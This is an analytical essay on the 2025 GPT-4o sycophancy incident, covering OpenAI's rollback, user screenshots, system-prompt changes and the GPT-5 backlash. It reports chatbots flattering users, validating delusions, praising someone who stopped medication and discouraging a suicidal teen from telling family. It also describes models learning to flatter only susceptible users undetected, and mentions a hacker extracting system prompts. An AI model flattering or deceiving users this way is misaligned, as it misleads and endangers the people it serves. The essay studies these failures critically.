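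The full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The ChatGPT teams met that day in an improvised war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. "We need to solve it frickin' quickly," Turley recalled thinking. On Tuesday, Altman announced that free users had the older version again and that paying users should have it later that day. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* confirms that everyone had it by late Tuesday. HH had therefore been everyone's default for about four days.

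OpenAI published a brief first explanation that night, and Jang answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. OpenAI published a longer explanation on Friday 2 May. Sources differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names a version from November 2024. GG is more likely, because OpenAI says it restored "the previous GPT‑4o version" and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG.

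### The replies that users posted

A Reddit user proposed selling excrement on a stick. VentureBeat reports that ChatGPT called the idea genius, suggested investing $30,000 and described the product as "performance art disguised as a gag gift".

A user on X told ChatGPT that they had sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster in an invented version of the trolley problem. The original thought experiment asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. According to CNN (2025), ChatGPT answered that the user had shown what they valued and added, "That's not 'wrong' — it's just revealing."

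The person who had stopped taking medication also told ChatGPT about a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you," and said it honoured their journey. Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, traces the exchange to Reddit and notes that OpenAI declined to comment on it.

The blogger and author Tim Urban pasted recent chapters of a manuscript into GPT-4o for feedback, then wrote on X, "now I feel like Mark Twain".

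These examples show what HH could produce, but not how often. A screenshot may leave out earlier messages or personal settings that affected the reply, and a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Del Valle's *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT praised someone who had stopped their medication and was hearing radio signals. When an editor at The Verge, the technology news site that published the article, entered the same text, ChatGPT gave a more measured answer. Some users were also baiting the model.

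OpenAI's admission is better evidence that the problem was widespread. The company said that, besides flattering users, HH had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people's mental health.

One much milder reply is closer to the breakfast seller's case. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it "has potential". People ridiculed the reply because the idea was silly, but someone with a plausible but unprofitable plan could have received the same reply and taken it as a real assessment.

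### The change to the system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before a conversation, normally hidden from users. Editing it can change a chatbot's behaviour within minutes because the model does not need retraining. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, but Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for extracting system prompts from models, had obtained the versions from before and after the change.

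*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and to "try to match the user's vibe". The new prompt read: "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

Willison reports in an update that OpenAI later confirmed the old prompt's line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the problem. Other observers said the line had been in the prompt for much longer. Changing the prompt had made the old wording look like the cause, and McLaughlin encouraged that reading by writing that OpenAI had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an "antidote". The new prompt was a stopgap until OpenAI restored the older model.

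Flattery learned in training remains in the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its output. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that prompting alone cannot easily reverse such behaviour. Jang also said that system prompts were too blunt to teach a model to disagree gracefully and that OpenAI was relying more on changes to training.

### Why this flattery was easy to see

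Because the change was sudden, people who used ChatGPT every day could compare its new replies with those from the week before, without knowing what an ideal reply would be. If OpenAI had made the same change in small steps over a year, users would have had no such contrast. Complaints about GG, the earlier version, show that users had already noticed some drift, but the response was much weaker.

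Users could also demonstrate the fault in a single picture. Many of the best-known prompts had an obvious right answer, so readers needed no expertise to see that ChatGPT had failed. Candour about a real business plan is a credence quality, meaning that users can't easily judge it even after following the advice. When users asked about soggy cereal or a toaster instead, anyone could judge ChatGPT's candour before relying on its advice. However, such tests mainly reveal indiscriminate praise, and a model that criticises absurd ideas but validates plausible bad ones would pass them.

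The third sign was that everyone received similar praise. TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn’t just hyping you up* warned readers that the chatbot's effusive tone was not reserved for their ideas. Praise is informative only if the person giving it is selective. Suppose one business plan in five is good. If an adviser praises 80% of the good plans and 10% of the poor ones, a praised plan has a 67% chance of being good. If the adviser praises 95% of both, the chance remains 20%. Users can't tell from one compliment which kind of adviser they have, but they can after seeing it call a hundred strangers geniuses.

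The same comparison is much less useful when advice is tailored to each user. The tactful reply to the breakfast seller would look unremarkable in a screenshot because its fault is an omission. A model could also go unnoticed if it flattered only susceptible users, as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to do.

Even obvious flattery could take time to recognise. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking for feedback on an outline and receiving increasingly extravagant praise, including "amazing" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed the praise until beginning to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate. A rating given in the first few minutes would probably have been a thumbs-up.

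### What moved OpenAI

OpenAI acted after public complaints, with no reported loss of customers. It says that it spent the weekend monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and that by Sunday the model was clearly not meeting its expectations. It has not published those signals, and neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries have reported that people cancelled subscriptions or moved to rivals. The latest usage figures that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, from the A/B test, suggested that the update increased usage.

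In Hirschman's terms, customers used voice (complaining) without exit (leaving). Four days is a short time to measure exit, especially among subscribers who pay by the month, so the lack of reported departures does not show that customers would have stayed. OpenAI may have acted because it expected them to leave, which would still count as market correction.

Voice had also reached OpenAI in two conflicting forms. Thumbs ratings had helped to train HH and then to justify its release. The posts on X and Reddit, unlike the ratings, were public and gave reasons. One user, Samuel Sparks, complained that ChatGPT treated almost any idea as "the next big thing" and asked it to explain why an idea was good or bad. A thumbs-down on such a reply would have shown OpenAI that he disliked it but not why.

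Some of the complaints were also hard for OpenAI to ignore because of who made them. VentureBeat's examples include Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, and Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Journalists soon reported the model's most alarming replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the affair an embarrassing stumble for the company's reputation.

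Other circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to reverse the update. Its own testers had expressed doubts, the behaviour went against its published rules, and it had an earlier version ready to restore. The reversal took about a day's work and caused some embarrassment. The speed of the response is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if a repair were expensive or if it had no popular older model to bring back.

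The company does not always need a public protest to withdraw a model. In June 2025, it withdrew a new version of o4-mini, another of its models, less than a week after deploying it. According to its release notes, automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. In April, by contrast, the company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it relied on public complaints to reveal the problem.

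### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's post of 29 April promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, to add safeguards for honesty, and to let users choose among several default personalities. The post of 2 May set out changes to the way it approves a model for release:

- OpenAI will treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It will do so on indirect measurements or expert judgement even when A/B results look good.
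- It will add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and better tests of whether models follow the *Model Spec*.
- It will give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing, and will improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- In some cases, it will let volunteers try an "alpha" version and comment before launch.
- It will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

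OpenAI also said that it had not fully recognized how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

If the first of these rules had been in force in April, Model Behavior's doubts could have stopped HH. That rule and the new evaluations could also catch subtle sycophancy, because they do not depend on users noticing it. An expert tester who checks the breakfast seller's figures will see that the reply ignores the loss on each order, and can object even if the seller is pleased, but an evaluation that only counted compliments would miss the problem.

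Several of the other promises still rely on what users notice and like. Volunteers who test early versions will probably resemble the enthusiasts who protested in April. They may be good at spotting a change in tone, but they have no particular advantage in spotting a missing calculation. Letting users choose a personality helps those who dislike flattery, but it also lets those who enjoy it ask for more.

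OpenAI also said that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This would help with praise that annoys users after a week, but less with cases like the breakfast seller, whose satisfaction may last for months. OpenAI did not commit in either post to stop using thumbs data as a reward.

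## What the rollback left in place (May to July 2025)

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the GPT-4o update of 27 March. GG had itself drawn complaints about flattery, and Altman's remark that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic covered GG as well as HH. According to their report, OpenAI chose GG because it had improved ChatGPT's mathematics, science and coding, and restoring an older version would have lost those gains. This reason is further evidence against the claim in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* that OpenAI restored the November 2024 version.

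OpenAI has published no sycophancy scores for the March 27 version of GPT-4o, which the rollback restored, so it is hard to say how sycophantic it was. eWeek (2025) traced the problem to that version, as Crouse had, but some of the trouble may be older. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Given the release date, at least some of these people had probably been using an earlier version. VentureBeat, on the other hand, described the restored model as "known for more balanced behavior", and it had provoked far less protest than the April update, though it may have been balanced only in comparison with that update.

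The choice of GG is a harder test of market correction than the withdrawal of HH, because removing the remaining sycophancy would have meant going back two versions instead of one, to a model that was weaker at coding and science. OpenAI didn't do it. Customers could not get the March improvements without the March personality. Someone who valued the better coding more than they minded the flattery would have chosen GG too, so OpenAI was not necessarily ignoring its users. Even so, a milder sycophancy survived because it came with improvements people wanted.

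GG had already been the default for four weeks before HH, and GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August.

### Testing the repaired model

Steven Adler had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code. After the rollback, Adler argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that OpenAI should obviously have tested for sycophancy. Adler also asked what such tests would have shown, then independently tested ChatGPT for sycophancy. The summary in Adler's newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, calls the results "extremely weird" and concludes that "we're a long way from making AI behave."

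Strange results are less surprising if sycophancy is several tendencies instead of one. *syco-bench*, a set of tests by the developer Tim Duffy that appeared around the time of the rollback, measures four of them. The breakfast seller could meet any of the four:

- **Picking sides:** the seller describes an argument with a friend about the plan, and the model favours whichever of them is the user.
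- **Mirroring:** the model rates the plan higher when the seller sounds keen on it and lower when the seller sounds doubtful.
- **Attribution bias:** the model rates the plan higher when the seller claims it than when someone else does.
- **Delusion acceptance:** the seller says that the breakfasts carry messages from the dead, and the model plays along.

Models differed substantially within each test, but the four sets of results were only weakly related. Duffy suggests that each test may capture a fairly independent aspect of sycophancy, or that some of the tests may not measure it well. If the aspects are independent, a company could train its model to challenge delusions without reducing its bias toward the user's business plans. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each test would pass all four only 41% of the time, so a company that released models after they passed just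 one test would often release a model that failed another.

An expert in Goldman's Fortune article warned that a sycophantic model may give the same person a different answer if the question is worded slightly differently. Duffy also ran the tests with and without the system prompt that each provider uses on its website. The comparison is useful because OpenAI's first repair changed the system prompt, and a test without that prompt would miss the change.

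The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), doubted that more tests would solve the problem. Hullman thought it naive of OpenAI to have treated a model's personality as separate from safety, given how much people had already said about chatbots persuading users of falsehoods. Hullman suggested that the company may have overlooked the change because it did not see emotional support as one of the models' uses. But Hullman also conceded that this was easier to see in hindsight, and that the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than those of a dangerous recipe.

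Hullman worried mainly that every new kind of feedback in training can upset behaviour that engineers thought they had settled. Each time, they would have to search the whole model again for faults while people kept finding new uses for it. Hullman also did not expect expert testers to provide a fixed standard. Testers may notice shifts that a benchmark misses, but they differ on what is appropriate, and their views will change as they learn what the models can do.

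Some tests avoid this difficulty because nobody has to judge the tone. A tester can submit the breakfast plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model's verdict changes, something is wrong, and the tester can run the same pair of prompts on every new version. But a model would also pass if it failed both times to notice that the plan loses money on each order. To catch that error, someone has to know what a good answer contains, and Hullman thought this kind of expert judgement was unstable.

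### Whether users had rejected flattery

The essayist Rohit Krishnan stressed how fast people had caught the fault. That is a fair point about HH, which OpenAI withdrew within a week of its release. Manufacturers of physical goods can rarely replace a defective product everywhere in a day. But GG had been out for a month before Altman admitted that the last couple of updates were annoying, and OpenAI fixed HH by going back to GG. Public protest worked quickly against the sharp change but was much less effective against the milder problem that came before it.

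Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who works on AI tools, questioned whether users had rejected flattery itself. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* (2025), written while HH was still in use, Goedecke argued that people were angry because the model was bad at flattery, at least with "jaded AI-familiar engineers", whom it praised so heavily that it broke the illusion. A dark pattern is a design that tricks users into doing something they would prefer not to do, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Goedecke put praise that keeps people talking to a chatbot in the same category.

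Some readers objected that sycophancy is not a dark pattern, because dark patterns have to be deliberate and sycophancy emerges from training. Goedecke replied that a broken "unsubscribe" button traps customers even if nobody intended it to, and that companies largely do encourage sycophancy on purpose, to keep users and to win public contests where people vote for the answer they like. OpenAI denies having intended HH's behaviour. Intent matters less for market correction than incentive does, because a firm that gains from a fault has less reason to look for it.

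Goedecke also repeats a story from Mikhail Parakhin, the former Microsoft executive, about the introduction of memory in chatbots. The developers first planned to let people see and edit the profiles that the system had written about them. But people were "ridiculously sensitive", and someone who read "has narcissistic tendencies" would insist that it was untrue. The developers hid the profiles, and Parakhin blamed the same sensitivity for the extreme sycophancy training that followed. This is weak evidence about HH, because Parakhin did not work at OpenAI. If the story is right, though, customers did complain and the firm did respond, by removing candour. (A profile can also be wrong, and people have good reason to object to an unfounded diagnosis.)

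Bad advice may even bring people back. Goedecke imagines a user who publishes a "groundbreaking" essay after the model encourages them, sees it ignored, and returns to the model for comfort. The breakfast seller could do the same after the business fails. In an ordinary market, a bad outcome gives customers a reason to leave, but here they can also get sympathy from the product that contributed to the failure. Goedecke gives no data on how often this happens.

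The argument is weaker on what most people want. Goedecke notes that the programmers complaining on X were not typical ChatGPT users and thinks it "at least plausible" that the average user loved the validation. Goedecke acknowledges that this is a guess, since only OpenAI had the figures. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that not everyone wants a chatbot that agrees with them, "but they do want one that understands them." A model could meet that wish by understanding the seller's hopes and then explaining the arithmetic. It could also meet it with the tactful reply that leaves the arithmetic out, and the seller might feel equally understood.

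Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, expected sycophancy to become harder to detect. He said that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and thought AI was not yet capable of a more skilful version but soon would be. Part of that skill had already appeared in the laboratory in 2024, when small models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to encourage only susceptible users. Standard tests did not detect this behaviour.

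Esben Kran, founder of the AI safety research firm Apart Research, told VentureBeat that OpenAI might now make sure sycophancy was "more competently developed", so that the same thing would happen again "without the public noticing". OpenAI's conduct gives some grounds for doubting that it would do this deliberately, since it described its mistakes in detail and promised launch tests that do not depend on public complaints. But it could also happen unintentionally. If engineers remove the kinds of flattery that people complain about and continue to reward approval, the kinds that remain will be those that nobody reports.

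A year without protests would fit Kran's prediction as well as it would fit a real repair, and only tests that do not rely on users' complaints can distinguish between them. Kran's firm had helped to build one such test, DarkBench, which examined models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google for six kinds of manipulative or untruthful behaviour, including sycophancy and attempts to form emotional bonds with users.

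Goedecke returned to the subject in 2026 with *Advanced AI sycophancy*, which suggests that newer models may flatter clever people by disagreeing with them, raising an objection that is easy to answer and leaves the user feeling rigorous. When Goedecke presented an argument in the order A, B, C, a model would recommend B, A, C. In a fresh conversation, the same model would sometimes praise the new order and then recommend A, B, C.

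If Goedecke is right, a test that counts disagreement as candour would give such a model a good score. But the circular advice may have a more ordinary cause. Someone who asks for feedback expects a suggestion, and a model with nothing useful to add may supply an arbitrary one. The evidence would be stronger if the model raised easy objections when the user seemed proud of a draft and serious ones when the same draft came from a stranger. Goedecke did not report such a comparison.

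### Ratings as a reward

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more interested in the practices OpenAI had kept. His *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* (2025) praises the company for publishing its account and for letting expert judgement block a launch, but finds no promise to stop using binary feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as a reward. He wanted OpenAI to use such ratings only to assess a model, and noted that ChatGPT was still occasionally asking, "Do you like this personality?"

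Emmett Shear, OpenAI's former interim chief executive, argued in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the reward signal should not come from users at all. His reasoning was that training a model hard on any signal pushes it toward easy ways of raising that signal. A model trained on a mathematics test may learn a trick that produces the right answer without sound working, but the damage stays within mathematics, whereas the easy ways to raise a signal from users are ways of influencing people. Ryan Lowe, who had worked at OpenAI, was more cautious and called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

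Mowshowitz added that ratings mislead when a reply's typical result differs greatly from its average result. Suppose a reassuring reply slightly pleases 999 people and persuades one more to give up a treatment they need. If all 1,000 press thumbs-up, the training data records 1,000 equal successes. The one serious harm may outweigh all the small pleasures, but a binary rating doesn't record its size, even if the person later regrets the rating.

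A ban on ratings would have a drawback, because a thumbs-down may point to a failure that no test covers. A company could learn only from thumbs-down ratings, but users can also give those because they dislike being corrected. It could also give ratings a small weight beside other rewards, as Han and colleagues did with heart reactions at Meta, but even the lower weight they tried reduced helpfulness somewhat.

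Using ratings only for assessment would still leave pressure toward flattery, because a company can select for flattery without training on it. Suppose OpenAI never again uses ratings as a reward but releases whichever of four finalists users like best. On average, the best of four scores about one standard deviation (the typical spread among finalists) above the mean in approval. If approval and flattery have a correlation of 0.5 across the finalists, the winner is also about half a standard deviation more flattering than average. Over five releases, each built on the last winner, flattery would rise by about two and a half standard deviations, though no single release would look like HH.

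Mowshowitz saw this danger and wrote that A/B tests push towards sycophancy just as thumbs ratings do. He proposed testing for everything in the *Model Spec* that a model might violate, and giving a veto to the experts who try out each version. OpenAI had promised something close to the veto. The veto's effect depends on whether the experts compare a new model with the previous one or with a fixed standard, since a model only slightly more sycophantic than the last would easily pass the first comparison.

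### People in crisis

While this argument went on, ChatGPT was giving some people much worse advice than to pursue a bad business plan. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The newspaper describes other conversations in which ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension, an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that his new formula would break the internet and that he should warn national security agencies.

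To an outsider these replies look as crude as anything HH produced, but the people who acted on them presumably took them for honest judgement and so saw nothing to complain about. The people who wrote to Altman in March described conversations they thought were incredible, so one of the company's first warnings was close to praise.

The newspaper's count cannot show how common such crises were or how many of them ChatGPT caused. Reporters found the cases that people told them about, and must have missed others. If one person in 10,000 has a first episode of psychosis in a given year, whatever software they use, then 50,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have one each year, or nearly 1,000 a week. Some of them would be talking to ChatGPT as they fell ill, so reporters could collect 50 such cases even if the chatbot were harmless. If it raised the risk by 5%, there would be 2,500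 extra cases a year, and no newspaper could detect the increase by gathering individual stories.

Readers of Hullman's post argued over the same question. One asked whether ChatGPT had simply given an outlet to an existing predisposition to mental illness. Another replied that online gambling seemed to have produced more problem gamblers in a Canadian province than casinos and lottery counters had. That reader added that people often go to a meeting or a sermon with a friend who can offer a second view, while most people use a phone alone. Finding a predisposition does not rule out the product as a contributing cause of the same crisis.

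The conversations are better evidence of cause than the total. A transcript in which the model introduces a false belief, or defends one the user had begun to doubt, at least shows how the model could have made things worse. A comparison between versions would be better still, but the closest available is an anecdote. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, reported receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" per day as usual when HH arrived. That suggests HH encouraged more grand ideas than GG did, though the number of messages one person receives is not a measure of illness.

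OpenAI could not have made the comparison at the time because it was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. After it replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, OpenAI analysed a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. There are no matching figures for the spring, so these percentages cannot show whether GG or HH made matters worse.

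People also disagree about how many users are at risk. Altman wrote that there could be serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this might understate the risk, because studies suggest that between 5% and 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Both statements could be true, since most people who are prone to delusions will never have a crisis with a chatbot. The larger group still matters for testing, because a trial that recruited only people who were already ill would leave out most of it.

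The best-known death happened before OpenAI released HH, the update it quickly withdrew. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in 2024 and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. The lawsuit his parents filed in August dates his death to 11 April, 13 days before OpenAI began releasing HH.

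HH's general release therefore cannot explain what happened to him. The dates do not show that GG was responsible either. It had been out for 15 days when he died, so it could have affected only the last part of his conversations. He had the earlier ones with an older version. Part of the failure had more to do with safeguards than with flattery, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations. But OpenAI returned its users on 29 April to GG, the version in general use when he died, and fixing HH's excesses would not have addressed what went wrong in his case.

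### Whether users left

If sycophancy drove customers away, the number of people using ChatGPT might show it. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025. In October, Altman put the figure at more than 800 million (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) puts the total at 1.2 billion, although this may include people who use the company's other products. These figures show no large loss of users over those 17 months.

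Totals reported this far apart could easily hide a loss of users. Between the first two figures, ChatGPT gained an average of about 13 million weekly users per week. If HH had driven away 2% of ChatGPT's users, or 10 million people, less than a week of growth at that rate would have replaced them. The totals also don't show when people cancel a paid subscription but keep using the free version.

User growth also cannot show what would have happened without the flattery. The published figure for October 2025 is 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If a more candid version would have reached 850 million, flattery lost the company 50 million users, but if it would have reached only 700 million, flattery brought in 100 million. During the same months, OpenAI was also improving its models and adding features, and millions of people were trying a chatbot for the first time.

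The growth rate is no more informative. It fell from about 9% a month between April and October 2025 to about 3.5% a month over the following year, after OpenAI had made its default model less validating. But growth usually slows as a product runs out of new people to reach, and rivals were improving too, so the slowdown doesn't prove that candour drives users away.

Users who wanted to leave could not be sure of finding anything better. Shear warned that other large providers had the same problem and named Microsoft's Copilot. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in every assistant they tested. In Hirschman's terms, exit puts pressure on a firm only if customers can switch to a product without the defect. Few people would know how to compare chatbots for candour.

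There is also some evidence that the people who fared worst were among the least likely to stop using ChatGPT. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because loneliness may also lead to heavy use. Either way, a company that measures success by how often people return would count them among its most satisfied users.

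OpenAI could isolate the effect of flattery by giving a randomly chosen group a more candid version for several months and comparing how many people in each group stayed, paid or cancelled. Its A/B test of HH, the flattering model, used the same method over a shorter period, and users returned to HH more often. OpenAI has not published a longer comparison.

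## A less flattering model meets protest and lawsuits (August 2025 to early 2026)

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. It had trained GPT-5 to flatter users less. Customers, who still remembered GPT-4o, were now reacting to a decrease in flattery rather than a sudden increase, as they had in April.

### OpenAI's measurements

GPT-5 combines several models with a router that sends each message to one of them. The fast model, gpt-5-main, handles most questions, and gpt-5-thinking reasons at length before answering harder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the release, says the company scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the launch announcement, adds that the training included examples that would normally lead a model to agree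 too readily, to teach it not to.

OpenAI then compared the new models with the latest GPT-4o in two ways. The offline test gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones but were meant to provoke sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. The launch announcement reports a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%, which is apparently the same result. Because of how the messages were chosen, the 14.5% figure does not measure how often GPT-4o flattered people in ordinary use.

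The second measurement used real conversations from early A/B tests. OpenAI scored a random sample of replies and found sycophancy 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. It did not publish the underlying rates, so the rate among free users could have fallen from 2% of replies to about 0.6%, or from 20% to about 6%.

These figures also suggest how much sycophancy remained after the rollback. Three months after OpenAI withdrew HH, GPT-4o still gave sycophantic replies three to four times as often as a model trained to avoid them.

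OpenAI has not published the test messages or the instructions for scoring replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the score would catch a tactful omission. This uncertainty matters more because OpenAI used a similar score as a reward in training. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of gushing replies but only 20% of tactful ones that mislead just as badly. If an old model gives 10 of each in every 100 replies, the grader flags 11. If training cuts the gushing replies to 1 but raises the tactful ones to 15, the grader flags about 4. Measured sycophancy falls by nearly two-thirds, although the actual number of sycophantic replies falls only from 20 to 16.

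Outside tests agree at least that GPT-5 was an improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found it less sycophantic than GPT-4o in ChatGPT's own interface, though still sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

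The improvement can also plausibly be traced to the April protest. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's main lesson from HH was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy, and it sped up work that had already begun. Complaints about crude flattery thus led to tests, which led to training that could reduce sycophancy in replies nobody had complained about. This is the best evidence so far that market correction can fix problems customers don't see.

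OpenAI wrote in the launch announcement that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction, though it said GPT-5 had made up for this with other gains. OpenAI also still used user approval in training. The router continues to be trained on how often users prefer a reply and when they switch models, as well as on measured correctness.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, along with o3, GPT-4.5 and other older models. Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period and that conversations started with GPT-4o would reopen in GPT-5.

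*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes thousands of users posting petitions and testimonials within hours. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The protest took its name from the hashtag #keep4o.

On 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users could select it. Free users had to stay with GPT-5. Altman later told reporters, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Fortune, 2025).

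OpenAI took about one day in August to promise GPT-4o's return, compared with about two days in April to decide to withdraw HH after its full release. The August decision was easier because the company could add an old model to the menu without removing the new one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* also describes users announcing that they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest, which nobody had reported users doing in April. In Hirschman's terms, some of them combined voice with exit, although nobody has published the number who left. OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers, whose payments it could lose.

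GPT-5's launch changed more than the model's candour, so the protest alone doesn't show that customers wanted the flattery back. On the first day, the router broke for several hours, and Altman admitted in a post that Willison (2025) preserved that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Users also lost several other models at the same time, and some complained about usage limits.

### What the protesters said they wanted

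In a post on the forum LessWrong, Newgas likened OpenAI to a cigarette company that realised its product was harmful, cut off its customers and then gave in when they were furious. Newgas suggested the company might conclude that much of a model's popularity depends on sycophancy rather than quality. Two studies of #keep4o posts show that people were angry about much else too.

Lai collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X, made between 6 and 14 August, and two researchers coded each one. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work or creative projects. About 6% did both, and more than half fitted none of the study's categories. A user who ran a creative business called the loss of the model without notice "a huge blow". Others wrote about comfort, grief and betrayal.

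Lai also asked what turned disappointment into a demand for rights. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights 27.7% of the time, compared with 14.9% for other posts, but they were not significantly more likely to mention grief or friendship. Resentment at having no choice therefore seems to have been a separate grievance. But the result depends heavily on 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also invoked rights. Posts that described the lost choice in milder terms invoked rights no more often than the rest.

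*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, sorted by GPT-4o mini. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Each could count under two headings, so the shares total more than 100%.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
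| Style and quality of the replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social and ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

Flattery does not appear in the table, but it could be hidden in the first two rows, because people who mistake validation for honest judgement do not ask a company to bring back validation. The breakfast seller might write that GPT-4o understood the business and that GPT-5 was cold, and either study would record attachment or a preference for GPT-4o's style. The posts therefore cannot show how much of GPT-4o's appeal came from subtle sycophancy. But a wish for flattery cannot be the whole explanation, since many people objected to losing a working method or to having no say.

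It is also unclear what change users were describing when they complained of coldness. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that later models had lost GPT-4o's empathy and concluded that they had not. If so, users may have been responding to a change in something else, such as caution or validation, and calling it a loss of empathy.

Protesters also showed little interest in switching. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. Lai suggests that this was because users saw their companion as part of the model. One user wrote of a character they had developed in ChatGPT, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A rival chatbot could be just as warm without replacing such a character. Customers this attached complain loudly but are reluctant to leave, so a company may lose few of them even if it treats them badly.

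Neither collection is a representative sample of ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from fewer than 400 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each. People who were content with GPT-5, or had not noticed the change, had no reason to use the hashtag.

### A blind comparison

Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. It paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations, including personal advice, venting and casual chat. Each evaluator wrote a prompt, saw a reply from each model, and chose between them without knowing which model had written which.

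The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%; the rest were ties. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in eight if people liked the two models equally. The evaluators found some problem with sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's.

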